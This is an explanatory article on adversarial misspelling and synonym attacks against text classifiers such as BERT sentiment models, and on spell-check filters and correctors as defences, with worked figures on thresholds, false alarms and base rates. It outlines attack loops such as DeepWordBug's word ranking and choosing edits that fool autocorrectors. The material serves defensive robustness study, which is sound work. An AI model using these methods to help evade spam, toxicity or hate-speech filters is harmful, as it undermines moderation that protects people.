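# Spell-Check Defences for Text Classifiers: Detecting Character-Level Attacks and Missing Synonym Substitutions

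## Text classifiers and the two kinds of attack

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam and not spam, or four news topics. A sentiment model is a classifier whose labels describe the opinion in the text, usually as positive or negative. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An attacker can make many of them assign a different label by changing a few letters or words, while people still read the text as having the same meaning.

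A character-level attack changes individual characters in a text to make the classifier mislabel it. The natural defence is spell-check filtering, which means any step before the classifier that checks the spelling and then rejects, flags or corrects the text. A synonym substitution attack has the same purpose but replaces whole words with correctly spelled words of similar meaning, so a spell checker has no errors to find.

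Deliberate misspellings now defeat neural networks, but the tactic is older than those networks. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) note in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that spammers have long used it to get past email filters, and they cite a method for reversing the misspellings from as early as 2005. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) add in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that people now also disguise hate speech this way.

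Pruthi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film review: "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment model correctly labelled it positive. Swapping two letters to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful" changed the label to negative, as did dropping the "o" from "downbeat".

### What a misspelling does to the input

A neural network computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into units and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The units can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and the swapped letters in "beuatiful" have a different effect in each case.

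A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary and replaces every string outside it with the same unknown-word token. "Beautiful" is in the vocabulary, and training has tied its vector to praise. "Beuatiful" is not in the vocabulary, so if an attacker misspells the word that way in "a triumph that is relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", the model loses that praise but still receives all the gloomy words. It hardly matters which letters the attacker changes, since "beuatiful", "beutiful" and "bxautiful" all become the same token.

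BERT, a 2018 language model that many classifiers build on, keeps common words whole and splits any other string into shorter "word pieces" from its vocabulary. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) show that "nature" stays whole, but the typo "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee" (for "rather") becomes "rat" and "hee". The vectors of these pieces do not add up to anything like the vector of the intended word.

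A character-level model receives b, e, u, a instead of b, e, a, u. It does not cope best with such edits, even though it needs no unknown-word token and loses no letters. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) found that a single edit often moves the model's representation of a word closer to some other word than to the original. For example, the nearest neighbour of "loral", an edit of "local", was "moral". In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

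Pruthi and colleagues measured the difference on film reviews with two labels, letting the attacker try every permitted edit and keep the most harmful. The first three rows of the table show versions of the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions.

| Input units | Accuracy with no attack (%) | After one edit (%) | After two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
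| Words and characters together | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

Coin tossing would score about 50%, so 14% means that an attacker with two edits can usually get the wrong label. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of options the attacker has. Inside "beautiful" there are six pairs of neighbouring letters to swap and about two hundred ways to insert a letter. A word-level model turns nearly all of these misspellings into the same unknown-word token, and if that doesn't change the label, the attacker has to try another word. For a character or word-piece model, each misspelling is a different input that might change the label. BERT differs from the other models in much more than its input units, so the fair comparison is between the whole-word and character rows, which show a large gap.

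*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of units affects language models, found that typing noise tended to hurt whole-word units more than small pieces. This seems to point the other way, but the noise was ordinary, such as slips of the finger and scanning errors, and the misspelled words broke into unfamiliar pieces. Small units can handle an average typo better and still give an attacker more chances to find the most damaging one.

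### Edits, budgets and measures

Character-level attacks usually use four kinds of edit. Swapping neighbouring letters turns "beautiful" into "beuatiful", dropping a letter gives "beutiful", adding one might give "beaurtiful", and replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard gives "beaytiful". Pruthi and colleagues edit only the inside of a word and leave short words and function words alone, because psychologists have found that people read jumbled words easily as long as the first and last letters stay in place. They also asked people to judge the sentiment of 50 attacked reviews that the model had got wrong, and the sentiment was unchanged in 48 of them.

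Attackers and defenders commonly measure the size of a change by edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. A drop, an addition or a replacement counts as 1. A swap counts as 2 because it takes two of these operations to undo. Edit distance measures only how similar the spellings are, so "bad" and "bat" are one edit apart, while the near-synonyms "beautiful" and "lovely" are nine edits apart.

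The other limit on an attacker is access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible change would increase the model's error. HotFlip uses these gradients to rank every possible letter replacement in one backward pass through the network, whereas trial and error would need a query for each. When Ebrahimi and colleagues let HotFlip change up to 10% of the characters in news texts, it made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the texts. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the model's answers. Most outsiders have only this kind of access to commercial services such as Google's Perspective, which scores messages for toxicity.

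Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked texts that the classifier labels correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attacker has changed them. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct labels that the attack changes, so it leaves out texts the classifier already had wrong. In the table, a single edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44.5 points from 90.3%, a success rate of about 49%.

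These numbers mean little without the attacker's budget. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used *TextAttack*, a software library that rebuilds published attacks from common parts, to run several attacks on one sentiment model with a clean accuracy of 77.3%. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which caps the number of words it may change, reduced accuracy to 59.0%. DeepWordBug, which caps total edit distance, reduced it to 23.5%. Much of that gap may come from how much each attack was allowed to change, so the comparison does not show that one is better designed than the other.

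### The attack loop

Character and synonym attacks mostly run on the same machinery. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues an attack has a goal (usually any wrong label), a set of constraints, a way of altering words, and a search method that decides which words to alter. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, surveyed the published attacks, and by far the most common search method in their catalogue is to rank the words by importance. In outline:

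1. Submit the original text and note the label and its score.
2. Remove or mask each word in turn, see how much the score changes, and sort the words by that change.
3. Alter the most important word within the constraints and submit the text again.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word, until the budget runs out.

The ranking matters because most words in a sentence have little effect on its label. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), one typo in the most informative word of each text cut a BERT sentiment model's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. One typo in the least informative word left it at 91.7%, and even ten typos in uninformative words left it at 83.9%.

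DeepWordBug is the standard black-box example. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) presented it in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. Their simplest way to score a word is to replace it with the unknown-word token and take the difference:

score(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the words of the text and F is the classifier's prediction score. For "beautiful" in the film review, the formula gives the score of the full sentence minus its score with "beautiful" blanked out. Two variants use only part of the sentence. The head score compares "A triumph, relentless and beautiful" with the same words without "beautiful", and the tail score compares "beautiful in its downbeat darkness" with "in its downbeat darkness". A fourth score is a weighted sum of the head and tail scores. All four require the classifier's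 numerical score, so this attack would be harder against a service that returned only a label.

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug misspells them one by one in that order until the total edit distance reaches the limit. It is cruder than the general loop because it doesn't check whether the label has already changed, but the number of queries it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

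Gao and colleagues tested it on eight datasets of news, product and restaurant reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and email. With the tail score and an edit distance of up to 30, the accuracy of a word-level model fell by an average of 68% relative to its original level. On the news set, for instance, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%, a relative loss of 76%. A character-level model lost 49% on average with the best of the scores. The choice among the four edits made little difference against the word-level model, as expected if every misspelling becomes the same token. Swaps did somewhat worse because each uses two units of the edit-distance budget.

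The budget of thirty one-letter edits was generous. That many edits touch about 16% of the words in an average email from the spam set, which is the case Gao and colleagues highlight, but the news items average only 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of the text there. Most people would probably find the result suspicious. The comparison with random choice is also odd. Misspelling randomly chosen words on the same budget lowered the model's score on the news set by barely more than one point, though thirty edits should reach most of the important words there however they are chosen. The single-typo result in *Adv-BERT* is cleaner evidence that ranking words by importance makes an attack more effective.

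Texts altered to fool one model usually fooled others too, cutting their accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, so keeping a model secret offers limited protection. The unknown-word token can also favour one class. In the spam data, about 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so turning words into unknowns worked better for making honest mail look like spam than for making spam look honest, which is the spammer's goal.

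### The same review with a synonym

A synonym substitution involves no misspelling. Replacing "beautiful" with "lovely", for example, gives "a triumph, relentless and lovely in its downbeat darkness". Any reasonable vocabulary includes "lovely", so a word-level model receives an ordinary vector instead of an unknown-word token. A word-piece model has no misspelling to break up, and a character-level model receives a sequence of letters that is common in its training data. A spell checker correctly accepts the sentence.

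Whether this substitution would change a label depends on the model, but similar ones do. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT sentiment model rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence after TextFooler, a synonym attack from 2019, replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless". In their tests on short film reviews, TextFooler changed 95% of a BERT model's correct labels by replacing 17% of the words, while DeepWordBug changed 81% by misspelling 19%. An attacker can therefore switch from misspellings to synonyms without becoming less effective.

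The success of a word-substitution attack depends largely on how freely it may choose replacements. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only one or two substitutions, each with the same part of speech and a very similar vector, they could change only 2% of the labels that a word-level sentiment model had predicted correctly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) treats synonym and character substitution as separate classes of attack, but notes that some attacks use both. A spell checker could catch only part of the change in these combined attacks.

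### Reject, flag or correct

If a text appears to have been altered, a defence can reject it, flag it for someone to review, or correct it before passing it to the classifier.

Rejection is the simplest response. Rejecting texts on which the classifier is unsure would not require a spell checker, but it would miss many attacks. On the spam data, 90% of the texts Gao and colleagues altered got a wrong label with more than 90% confidence. The problem with a spelling filter is its false alarm rate, the share of unattacked texts that it flags. Kumar and colleagues were building a WhatsApp system to screen applicants for blue-collar jobs. Many of the applicants were not college graduates, and their replies, typed on phone keypads, contained many typos and spelling mistakes. A filter that rejected misspelled messages would have turned away the people the system was for. Flagging is gentler because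 a false alarm doesn't block the sender's message, but someone has to review the flagged messages.

Most of the published work concentrates on correction because it lets every message through. This work includes a small test that Gao and colleagues ran with an off-the-shelf autocorrector. In the running example, a corrector that changes "beuatiful" back to "beautiful" also restores the positive label. But if the corrector guesses the wrong word, the classifier receives a well-spelled sentence that the author never wrote.

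## How a spell checker detects altered words

Whether a filter rejects, flags or corrects a text, it first has to find the altered words. The simplest detector looks up each word in a dictionary and flags the text when too many are missing:

flag the text if (missing words ÷ all words) > t

The operator chooses the threshold t. In "A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness", one of the nine words, or 11%, is missing from the dictionary, so a filter with t set to 5% flags the review. A filter can also use the number of missing words instead of their share.

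### Lookup and threshold

A spell checker has to split text into words before it can look them up. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, built a checker for Wikipedia articles that splits the text at spaces and separates punctuation from words, so "triumph," becomes "triumph" and a comma. It also splits contractions in two, keeps the commas and points inside numbers, and replaces each string of digits with a placeholder for its length. A dictionary filter would normally ignore capitals too, since "Triumph" at the start of a sentence is the same word as "triumph".

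Spell checkers often store the dictionary as a hash table, as *Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm Based on Yahoo! N-Grams Dataset* (2012) notes. In such a table, finding a word among a million takes about as long as finding one among a thousand. A string that fails the lookup is either a non-word error, like "beuatiful", or a correct word that the dictionary lacks. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) uses the same out-of-vocabulary test to find non-word errors in stored data. The test can't find real-word errors, misspellings that produce another dictionary word, such as "bat" for "bad".

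Many names, numbers, web addresses and product codes would also fail the lookup, so a practical filter needs exceptions, which attackers can exploit. A filter that skips strings containing digits will miss "fo0lish", where a zero replaces the second "o". This edit comes from *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), which describes an attack that misspells some words and replaces others. If the filter skips capitalised words because they might be names, it will miss "Beuatiful". Looking up names in a second list is safer, provided the list is good.

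The right threshold depends on the length of the text. Suppose each word of an unattacked text has a 1% chance of being missing from the dictionary, independently of the others. A text of n words then has at least one missing word with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9% for the nine-word review and 87% for a review of 200 words. Flagging every text with a missing word would therefore flag most long reviews.

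With t at 5%, the 200-word review would need more than ten missing words to be flagged. It has two on average, so it will almost never reach that by chance. An attack that misspelled 19% of the words, as DeepWordBug did in tests by Morris and colleagues, would add 38. Long texts with many edits are therefore easy to detect, but an attacker may not need many. One edit halved BERT's accuracy on the film reviews used by Pruthi and colleagues, and no threshold can distinguish a single deliberate edit from a single typo.

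In real texts, missing words also come in clusters, which this calculation does not account for. If the dictionary lacks the name of a film's director, that name alone may cause a dozen failed lookups in a long review. Counting each different missing word once would reduce this effect.

### The sparse-dictionary argument

Gao and colleagues argue that misspelling a word rarely produces another word because so few strings of letters are words. Seven letters can form 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words of all lengths, so fewer than one seven-letter string in 160,000 can be a word. Their edits of "computer" include "comptuer", "compter" and "comnputer", and a dictionary would catch all three. Li and colleagues make the same argument for words of any length n, with 26ⁿ possible strings.

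The conclusion is roughly right for long words, but the calculation doesn't support it. The calculation gives the chance that seven random letters form a word. An attacker starts from a real word and changes a letter or two, and words tend to be spelled similarly to other words. The calculation should instead count how many of the strings one edit away from the original word are also words.

For a word of n letters, an attacker can make n deletions, n − 1 swaps of neighbouring letters, 25n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions, for a total of 53n + 25 edits. A few of these give the same string. For example, inserting an "a" before or after the "a" in "bad" produces "baad".

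| | "bad" | "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 3 | 9 |
| Swaps | 2 | 8 |
| Replacements | 75 | 225 |
| Insertions | 104 | 260 |
| All edits | 184 | 502 |
| Different strings | 181 | 493 |
| Familiar words among them | at least 24 | none |

The words near "bad" include "dad", "mad", "sad", "bed", "bid", "bag", "bat", "band" and "bead", and a large dictionary would add rarer ones such as "baud". So at least 13% of the different strings would pass the lookup. This is partly because "bad" is short, and there are only 17,576 three-letter strings. "Beautiful" has no familiar neighbour, and even "beautify" is two edits away.

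*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of software that reads text from images, measured how often random letter changes turn a word into another real word. It took words that the software had misread and randomly corrupted the correct version of each 20 times, replacing, inserting and deleting the same numbers of letters as the software had. In English, this produced another real word 5% to 22% of the time, depending on the material and the type of software. For printed German, where words are longer, it was 3% to 5%. The study counted a string as a real word only if it occurred at least twice in its reference texts, so a full dictionary would probably give higher figures. Misread words are not a sample of the words an attacker would choose, but these percentages are a far better guide than one in 160,000.

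The same study tested general vision-language models, which have learned from large amounts of text, on English handwriting. When the models misread letters, 57% of the errors formed another real word, compared with 14% by chance. An attacker who picks edits from a dictionary could produce real words at least as often when altering short words.

Most published attacks don't try to turn words into other real words. The limits that Pruthi and colleagues set to keep the text readable also make their attack more likely to alter long words, which tend to have few real words one edit away. Detection is even more likely when an attack alters several words. If 20% of edits produced real words, three edited words would all pass the dictionary lookup less than 1% of the time. The lookup is weakest when the label depends on a single short word, and many opinion words are short. "Fun" is one letter from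 "gun" and "run", and "good" is one letter from "food" and "god".

### Real-word errors and context

To catch "bat" written for "bad", a checker has to detect that the word does not fit the sentence. The older method uses confusion sets, which are groups of words that people often mix up, such as {hear, here} in Golding and Roth's (1999) *A Winnow-Based Approach to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*. Whenever either word appears, the program uses the surrounding words to predict which one the writer meant. *A Bayesian hybrid method for context-sensitive spelling correction* does the same for {desert, dessert}.

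Golding and Roth took most of their confusion sets from a dictionary's list of commonly confused words, mainly words that sound alike. The list covers mistakes people often make, but an attacker has no reason to stick to it. If an attacker changed "bad" to "bat", a checker with only these sets would miss the change because the two words do not sound alike.

Wilcox-O'Hearn instead let the program build the sets. Each vocabulary word's set contains all the vocabulary words one edit away, counting a swap as one edit. The program then uses a trigram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the two before it, to choose the word that fits best. In "the acting was bat", the program compares "bat" with "bad", "bar", "bag" and the other words in its set.

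It must also have some reluctance to change what the writer wrote. For an observed sentence S, the program looks for the intended sentence S′ with the highest value of

P(S′) × P(S | S′)

The first factor is the trigram model's probability for S′, and the second is the probability that someone who meant S′ would type S. Each word has a fixed probability α of being typed as intended, and the remaining 1 − α is divided equally among its neighbours. If α is 0.995 and "bad" has 24 neighbours, the program changes "bat" to "bad" only if this makes the sentence at least about 4,800 times as probable under the trigram model.

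Wilcox-O'Hearn tested the method on Wikipedia text in which each word that had a neighbour was given a 1 in 200 chance of being replaced by one at random. Given an original sentence and its altered version, the trigram model identified the original 94.9% of the time. Finding the errors in unmarked text was much harder. At a setting that changed words readily, the program found 77.1% of the errors, but only 17.6% of the words it flagged were errors. At a cautious setting, it found only 41.2% of the errors, but 61.1% of the words it flagged were errors.

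The model's 5% failure rate explains the gap. If the model rates a neighbour as more probable for one correct word in twenty, a 200-word passage with only one real error contains about ten such words. Many of the false corrections changed names, such as "Riddle" to "Middle" and "Beatty" to "Beauty". In an article about jet engines, the program kept changing "engines" to "engine", although "engines" occurred 79 times.

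Earlier tests could hide this problem. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* reports that Mays and colleagues (1991) detected and corrected 73% of the errors in 8,628 sentences, each with exactly one real-word error. When nearly every sentence contains an error, a program that changes words freely will often be right. Another detector in the same paper found 62% of real-word errors, and 35% of its flags were correct.

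These trigram figures don't show the limit of what context can do, because a current language model can use the whole text to assess whether a word fits. Detectors such as DISP are also trained on attacked texts to identify words that look altered. But even a much better model has to classify many correct words for every altered one.

### False alarms

A word processor can leave the decision to the writer, who knows when a name is spelled correctly, but a filter in front of a classifier usually has nobody to ask. Wilcox-O'Hearn points out that most language software outside editing tools treats an unknown word as new rather than as a mistake, because any natural text contains rare words and names. A spell-check filter makes the opposite assumption, so it can flag correctly spelled words from people who aren't attacking the classifier.

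Ordinary typos are the hardest false alarms to avoid. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four basic kinds of typo, which are the same four edits that attackers use. In the TextBugger user study, which used film reviews and online comments, 34.5% of all errors were in the original texts. Half of the texts were unattacked, so added errors probably made up a larger share in the attacked texts than that figure suggests. The original errors also included grammatical mistakes, which a dictionary would not flag. Even so, a filter has to allow for errors in the original text. Participants found 38.0% of the original errors and 30.1% of the added ones.

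Correct texts from some sources fail the lookup much more often than those from others. Edited text contains relatively few typos. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected 9,370 English typos from 320,000 Wikipedia pages, though its method finds only typos that someone later corrected. *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014) compared tweets with news reports, using a dictionary of 144,000 entries, almost three times the size that Gao and colleagues assume. Words outside the dictionary were 2 to 2.5 times as common in the tweets. To imitate tweets, the researchers altered news text until the dictionary covered only 58.3% of its words.

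If two in five words in a typical tweet are missing from the spell checker's dictionary, a 5% threshold would flag nearly all tweets. A threshold high enough to let tweets through would also pass a film review in which an attacker had misspelled a fifth of the words. An operator therefore has to set the threshold t separately for each kind of text, using unattacked examples of that kind.

People may also set off the filter more often than machines do. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents chatted together. The people made spelling errors at a higher rate than any of the language models, though the most error-prone model, Qwen2.5-14B, came close. A spam program that uses a language model could therefore pass a spelling filter more easily than a human customer could.

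Spell checkers can flag names as errors even in carefully edited text. In 2024 a British campaign called I Am Not A Typo tested the names given to at least three children in England and Wales in 2021. Cambrian News' *The Welsh names most commonly deemed typos by autocorrect* reports that Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names (41%) as wrong. This percentage counts rare names as much as common ones, so it is not the share of people with a flagged name. The dictionary flagged seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names, including Alys and Seren.

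In the campaign's later survey, 41% of UK adults said that software had changed their name or flagged it as incorrect (MadTech Mag, 2025). These errors affect some names more than others. The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024) gives the examples of two campaigners, Dhruti and Rashmi, whose names autocorrect changed to "Dorito" and "Sashimi".

Microsoft has since updated its dictionary, and Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that thousands of names are no longer flagged. The 2024 figure is out of date for that product, but a filter that uses another word list may still have the same gaps. Microsoft says no dictionary can include every name.

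New words can also trigger false alarms. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) notes that this often happens with "agentic", a recent word for AI systems that act on their own. Slang and dialect are difficult because the writer meant to use the unusual spelling. Sperduti and Moreo explain that sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because people choose spellings to show where they come from or which group they belong to. Even standard English has more than one correct spelling for some words, such as British "labour" and American "labor".

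People also stretch words such as "wow" for emphasis, typically when giving an opinion. On a review site, a spelling filter would therefore be most likely to flag the strongest opinions, which should be the easiest for a sentiment model to label.

*Parallel Spell-Checking Algorithm* argues that larger and broader dictionaries are the only way to improve spell checking, and it takes its words from a huge collection of web text. A larger dictionary helps a filter against attackers only up to a point, because each added word removes some false alarms but also gives the attacker another real word that the filter will accept. A word list drawn from ordinary text also picks up misspellings. Wilcox-O'Hearn's program accepted any word that occurred at least twice in its training text, so its vocabulary included "wast", a typo for "was". A year of the *Wall Street Journal* contained "milllion" six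 times.

Collecting more text never completes the list either. A sample of the newspaper contained 44,035 different words, and doubling the sample raised the number to 58,477. About two thirds of these words occurred only once. Requiring a word to appear several times before it enters the dictionary would keep out most typos, but also many genuine words.

### Other languages

When a message mixes English and Spanish, almost every Spanish word fails an English dictionary lookup. The filter can check each word against both dictionaries, but then it misses a change from "hero" to "pero" (Spanish for "but"). Identifying each word's language first would avoid some of these errors, although the language of a misspelled word is harder to identify.

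Good dictionaries are also harder to find for some languages than for others. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* left Hindi out of one of its comparisons because the Hindi word list recognised few words. A filter built on that list would flag most Hindi texts, whether or not they had been attacked.

The method does not work for Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. Typing software enters whole characters, so a typing mistake usually produces a wrong character rather than a malformed one, and looking up single characters would find nothing. One substitute is to check whether two neighbouring characters ever occur together. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* used this check to decide whether an error in Chinese had produced something real.

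Chinese spell checkers rely on context and confusion sets instead. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* (2023) uses a confusion set with 5,303 characters and 216,483 possible errors, about 40 for each character. It counts detection in a sentence as correct only if the program finds every error there. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call spelling checks unsuitable for languages like Chinese. That is fair for dictionary lookup but too broad, since context-based checkers exist. A Chinese filter still has to treat every error as a real-word error, without the easy detections that non-words provide in English.

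### Base rates

A filter can detect nearly every attack even when most of the texts it flags are unattacked. Suppose 1% of texts are attacked, and the filter flags 95% of those but also 20% of unattacked texts. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are attacked, and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 unattacked texts, so only 95 of its 2,075 flags, or 4.6%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of texts that are attacked, d the share of attacks detected and f the false alarm rate, then

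share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Even if the filter caught every attack, the share would rise only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more, as the table shows for a filter that detects 95% of attacks.

| Share of texts attacked | Flags right at 20% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 16.1% | 49.0% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
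| 50% | 82.6% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Published results often come from tests with as many attacked texts as clean ones, as in the bottom row. If 83% of a detector's flags are correct in such a test, fewer than 5% would be correct on a site where one text in a hundred is attacked.

The experiment on Wikipedia text shows the same effect with real measurements. When Wilcox-O'Hearn raised the error rate from 1 in 200 words to 1 in 20, the program, at the setting that flagged words most readily, still found 77.1% of the errors, but the share of its flags that were correct rose from 17.6% to 69.0%. This share rose because there were more errors to find, not because the program had improved. The figures imply that it flagged a little under 2% of the correct words in both cases.

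The same figures suggest that a 20% false alarm rate is plausible for a context-based checker. At the cautious setting, the program flagged about 0.13% of correct words. If those false flags were independent, about 23% of clean 200-word texts would contain at least one. The actual share would be lower, since the program tended to repeat the same mistake within an article.

If 1% of texts are attacked, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be right. The filter would have to pass 999 of every 1,000 unattacked texts, despite their typos, unusual names and slang, and still catch nearly every attack.

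## Correcting misspellings before classification

A corrector replaces each word that fails the dictionary lookup with the most likely real word, so a false alarm changes one word wrongly instead of blocking the message. Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems already run a correction step before software designed for clean text. They distinguish spelling correction, which repairs accidental typos, from text normalisation, which also turns slang and other unconventional forms into standard language. Attackers misspell on purpose, but most of their edits look like typos, so defenders have mainly tried spelling correction.

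### Candidates and the noisy-channel rule

Norvig, in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, fits a simple corrector into about half a page of code and aims for 80 or 90% accuracy. Programming Praxis' *A Statisticle Speling Korrecter* (2009) describes its rule, which comes down to four steps:

1. If the word occurs in a large collection of text, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, generate every string one edit away and keep those that occur in the collection. If there are any, choose the most frequent.
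3. If there are none, do the same with strings two edits away.
4. If there are still none, leave the word unchanged.

Correctors usually count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit, although Levenshtein distance counts it as two. For "beuatiful", step 2 generates about 500 strings, and "beautiful" is the only known word among them, so the corrector restores it.

Most short words have several candidates, and the most frequent isn't always the most likely. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, derive a better rule by treating a misspelling as a real word that has passed through a "noisy channel", such as a careless typist. If w is the string in the text and c is a candidate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer meant c:

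P(c | w) = P(c) × P(w | c) ÷ P(w)

P(w) is the same for every candidate, so the corrector can ignore it and choose the c with the highest value of

P(c) × P(w | c)

This is the rule that Wilcox-O'Hearn applied to whole sentences, now applied to a single word. P(c) is the share of words in a large collection that are c. P(w | c) is the probability of the slip that turns c into w, estimated from lists of real misspellings. For instance, to estimate how likely people are to type "e" for "o", the program divides the number of times they did so by the number of times "o" occurs. Norvig's simpler rule amounts to assuming that all one-edit slips are equally likely and that each is far more likely than any two-edit slip.

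### When two candidates compete

Jurafsky and Martin work through the misspelling "acress", which has six candidate corrections one edit away. They take the word frequencies from a collection of 404 million words. "Acres" can become "acress" in two ways, which they add together in the table.

| Candidate c | P(c), per million | P("acress" given c), per million | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 299 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
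| actress | 23.1 | 117 | 2.7 |
| acres | 31.8 | 66.3 | 2.1 |
| access | 91.6 | 0.209 | 0.019 |
| caress | 1.70 | 1.64 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 0.544 | 1.44 | 0.00078 |

A text described a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her, so "acress" should be corrected to "actress". "Across" is 13 times as common as "actress", but people leave out the "t" of "actress" much more often than they type "e" for the "o" of "across". These two effects almost cancel, but "across" scores slightly higher and is wrongly chosen.

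The neighbouring words make "actress" the likelier correction. "Whose" follows "actress" about 170 times as often as it follows "across", while "versatile" is equally likely before either. When Jurafsky and Martin use these probabilities instead of word frequency alone, "actress" comes out roughly 2,000 times as likely as "across". Alshemali and Kalita (2019) likewise combined edit distance, word frequency and context in a corrector meant to protect text classifiers.

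In the review, confusing "actress" with "across" would probably not change a sentiment model's answer. But attackers target the words that most affect the label. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, give the example of a restaurant review that begins "never coming here again". Changing "never" to "enver" turned the label from negative to positive, and a Python autocorrector failed to restore the word. They attribute this failure to edit distance, since a swap counts as two edits. A corrector that counts swaps this way would find "ever" closer to "enver" than "never" is, and choosing "ever" would remove the negation that made the review negative.

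The slip probabilities also have a weakness as a defence, because they describe accidental typing errors and an attacker can choose errors that typists rarely make. For example, people very rarely type "r" for the second "c" of "access". If an attacker does so deliberately, producing "acress", the rule rates "across" about 150 times as likely as "access", and the classifier receives the wrong word.

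### An autocorrector against DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues ran an early test of an ordinary autocorrector as a defence for a neural text classifier. The classifier, a word-level LSTM (a type of recurrent network), sorted items from the AG's News collection into four topics. They attacked it with DeepWordBug, using an edit distance of up to 30 per text, then passed the altered texts through version 0.3.0 of the Python package autocorrect. Without the corrector, accuracy on unaltered texts was 88.45%. The last column shows how much of the lost accuracy the corrector recovered.

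| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack (%) | With autocorrect (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insertion | 12.28 | 82.07 | 92 |
| One swap | 14.77 | 77.34 | 85 |
| One replacement | 12.28 | 74.85 | 82 |
| One deletion | 14.06 | 62.43 | 65 |
| Two replacements | 11.90 | 54.54 | 56 |
| Two deletions | 14.25 | 33.67 | 26 |

The corrector worked against some edits but not others, whereas without it the attacker's choice of edit made almost no difference. With the corrector, the classifier was only six points below its clean accuracy after one insertion per word, but after two deletions it was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

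Correctors repaired swaps well here, which counts against Liu and colleagues' explanation for "enver". If correctors generally failed beyond a Levenshtein distance of one, swaps, which have a distance of two, should have been about as hard to repair as two replacements. The number of plausible alternatives seems to matter more than the distance.

The better results probably overstate how well the defence works. DeepWordBug's edits were selected against the undefended classifier, not for their ability to get past autocorrect. An adaptive attack could test edits against the classifier and corrector together until it found misspellings that autocorrect would get wrong. Gao and colleagues also don't report accuracy on unattacked texts that have been through the corrector, so their test doesn't show how the defence affects accuracy when there is no attack.

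### Why missing letters are harder to restore

Gao and colleagues don't explain why deletions did so much more damage, but their own example of the word "team" suggests a reason.

| Edit | Result | Familiar words one edit away |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | tezam | team |
| Replacement | texm | team, teem, term, text |
| Swap | taem | team, tame, teem, them |
| Deletion | tem | team, gem, hem, item, stem, tea, teem, temp, ten, term, them and others |

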